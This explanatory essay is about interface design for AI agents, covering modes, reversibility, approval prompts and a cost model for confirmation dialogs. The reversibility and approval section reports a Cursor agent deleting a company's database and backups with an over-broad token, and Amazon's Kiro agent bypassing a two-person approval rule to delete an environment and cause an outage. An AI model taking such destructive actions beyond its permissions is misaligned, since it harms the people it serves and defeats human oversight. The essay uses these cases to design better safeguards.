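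Article 14 covers high-risk AI, which includes AI for certain uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk just because people may rely on it too much, but a tool for ranking job applicants normally would be, even if it ran on the same model. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most of these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies with a high-risk system need to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies.

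### The evidence for six recommendations

| Recommendation | Tested on AI assistants | Tested on other systems | Argued only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the active mode visible | No known test of mode errors | A pink screen reduced errors in a text editor, but most pilots in a simulator missed small mode letters | Showing what would trigger the next change |
| Announce mode changes | No known test of mode errors | Sounds reduced errors in a text editor and a drawing program | Announcing changes that an agent makes by itself |
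| Reduce the number of modes | No known test of mode errors | Pilots entered changes faster in a modeless system, but nobody counted mode errors | Fewer modes will mean fewer mode errors |
| Reveal advanced controls only when needed | No direct test | Beginners did better with advanced functions blocked, but hiding features makes people less aware of them | Matching the interface to the complexity of the task |
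| Make actions reversible | An agent corrected hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, without real users | People missed fewer rare targets when they could take back an answer, at least in easier searches | Undo will protect users better than prompts |
| Ask for approval of plans or serious steps only | Fewer prompts saved a little time but didn't lead people to block more unwanted actions | No known test | People will judge a few important requests better than many routine ones |

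The advice about modes has the least support from evidence on assistants. The older experiments on visibility and announcements at least measured the right thing, and a clear signal very likely helps some users of assistants. The argument for fewer modes is weaker. O'Reilly's *Modes Are Not Always Bad* points out that an interface without modes has to offer many more actions at once, and argues that modes cause trouble only when they are unexpected, hard to notice or hard to leave.

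The best evidence for holding back advanced controls is *Training Wheels in a User Interface* (Carroll and Carrithers, 1984). New users of a word processor worked with either the full program or a version that blocked functions beginners often triggered by mistake. Users of the restricted version got started faster and did better work. They also spent less time on errors, including types of error that the restricted version didn't block. But the blocked functions still appeared in the menus, so the experiment supports disabling controls more than hiding them.

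Hiding controls can keep users from learning what a tool offers, and a short test may not reveal this. In *Beyond Performance* (2010), Findlater and McGrenere found that interfaces tailored to the current task could make people faster but less aware of other features. Users who don't know that an assistant has a higher reasoning level can't choose it when it would help. Revealing controls gradually therefore works best if the assistant mentions a hidden control when it becomes relevant.

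Reversibility needs planning before the agent starts work. In 42 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, people couldn't undo or properly correct what had gone wrong. Some involved false statements that kept returning after a correction, and others involved actions that had destroyed whatever was needed to reverse them. The Cursor agent that deleted a company's database and backups used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. A narrower token or backups the agent couldn't reach would have helped, but an undo button wouldn't have.

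Requiring approval for serious steps can fail for a similar reason. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems. But when an engineer assigned the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, it inherited the engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed that requirement. It then deleted and recreated an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An approval rule has to apply to the agent, whatever permissions the person who started it has.

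### When the recommendations conflict

Some of these recommendations contradict each other. Reducing the number of controls can leave users without one they need. Wang and colleagues found that people could often hand a task to the system or shut it down, but had few options in between. For example, when a Figma design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature.

Designers can resolve some of these conflicts by treating a control and its indicator separately. A permission menu can stay hidden until the user wants to change the mode, while the current mode stays on screen. For a personality setting, both the control and the indicator can probably stay hidden, because users will notice an unwanted tone and it will do them little harm.

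Announcements compete for attention. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to interrupt people as little as the situation allows, because a misleading interruption can make their decisions worse. A reasonable compromise is to interrupt the user when the agent gains freedom to act and only update the indicator when it loses some. A user who misses a switch to manual approval will soon see a prompt, but one who misses a switch to automatic approval may see nothing until the agent has already caused harm.

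The conflict between reducing friction and adding checks is harder to resolve, but estimating the harm from an undetected error helps. Suppose an agent deletes files, and one deletion in 100 is unwanted. (All the figures are invented.) Permanently losing a file wastes five hours of the user's time, or 18,000 seconds. An approval prompt takes 10 seconds and stops half of the unwanted deletions.

If deletion is permanent, the average loss is 18,000 / 100 = 180 seconds per deletion. The prompt takes 10 seconds and saves half of that loss, or 90 seconds, so it is worth using.

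Now suppose deleted files stay in a trash folder for 30 days. The user notices 90% of the unwanted deletions in time and restores each file in a minute. The average loss falls to

0.01 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 18,000) ≈ 18.5 seconds.

| | Average loss per deletion | Saved by adding a prompt | Time the prompt takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 180 seconds | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Trash folder | 18.5 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 10 seconds |
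| Trash folder and weekly list of deletions | 9.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 10 seconds |

The trash folder saves more than the prompt does and takes no effort from the user until something goes wrong. With the folder in place, the prompt is no longer quite worth the time it takes. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from unwanted deletions that nobody notices, so the next improvement should make those easier to notice. The last row assumes that a weekly list of deletions halves the share that go unnoticed. For an agent that deletes 20 files a week, the list is worthwhile if it takes less than about three minutes to read.

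By the same method, a prompt is more likely to be worth the interruption before a payment or an email to a customer, because an error there can do its full harm even if the sender notices it at once.

The chance that an error goes unnoticed is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because unnoticed errors don't show up in complaints or support requests. Designers can estimate it by planting harmless errors in a trial and counting how many the users miss.
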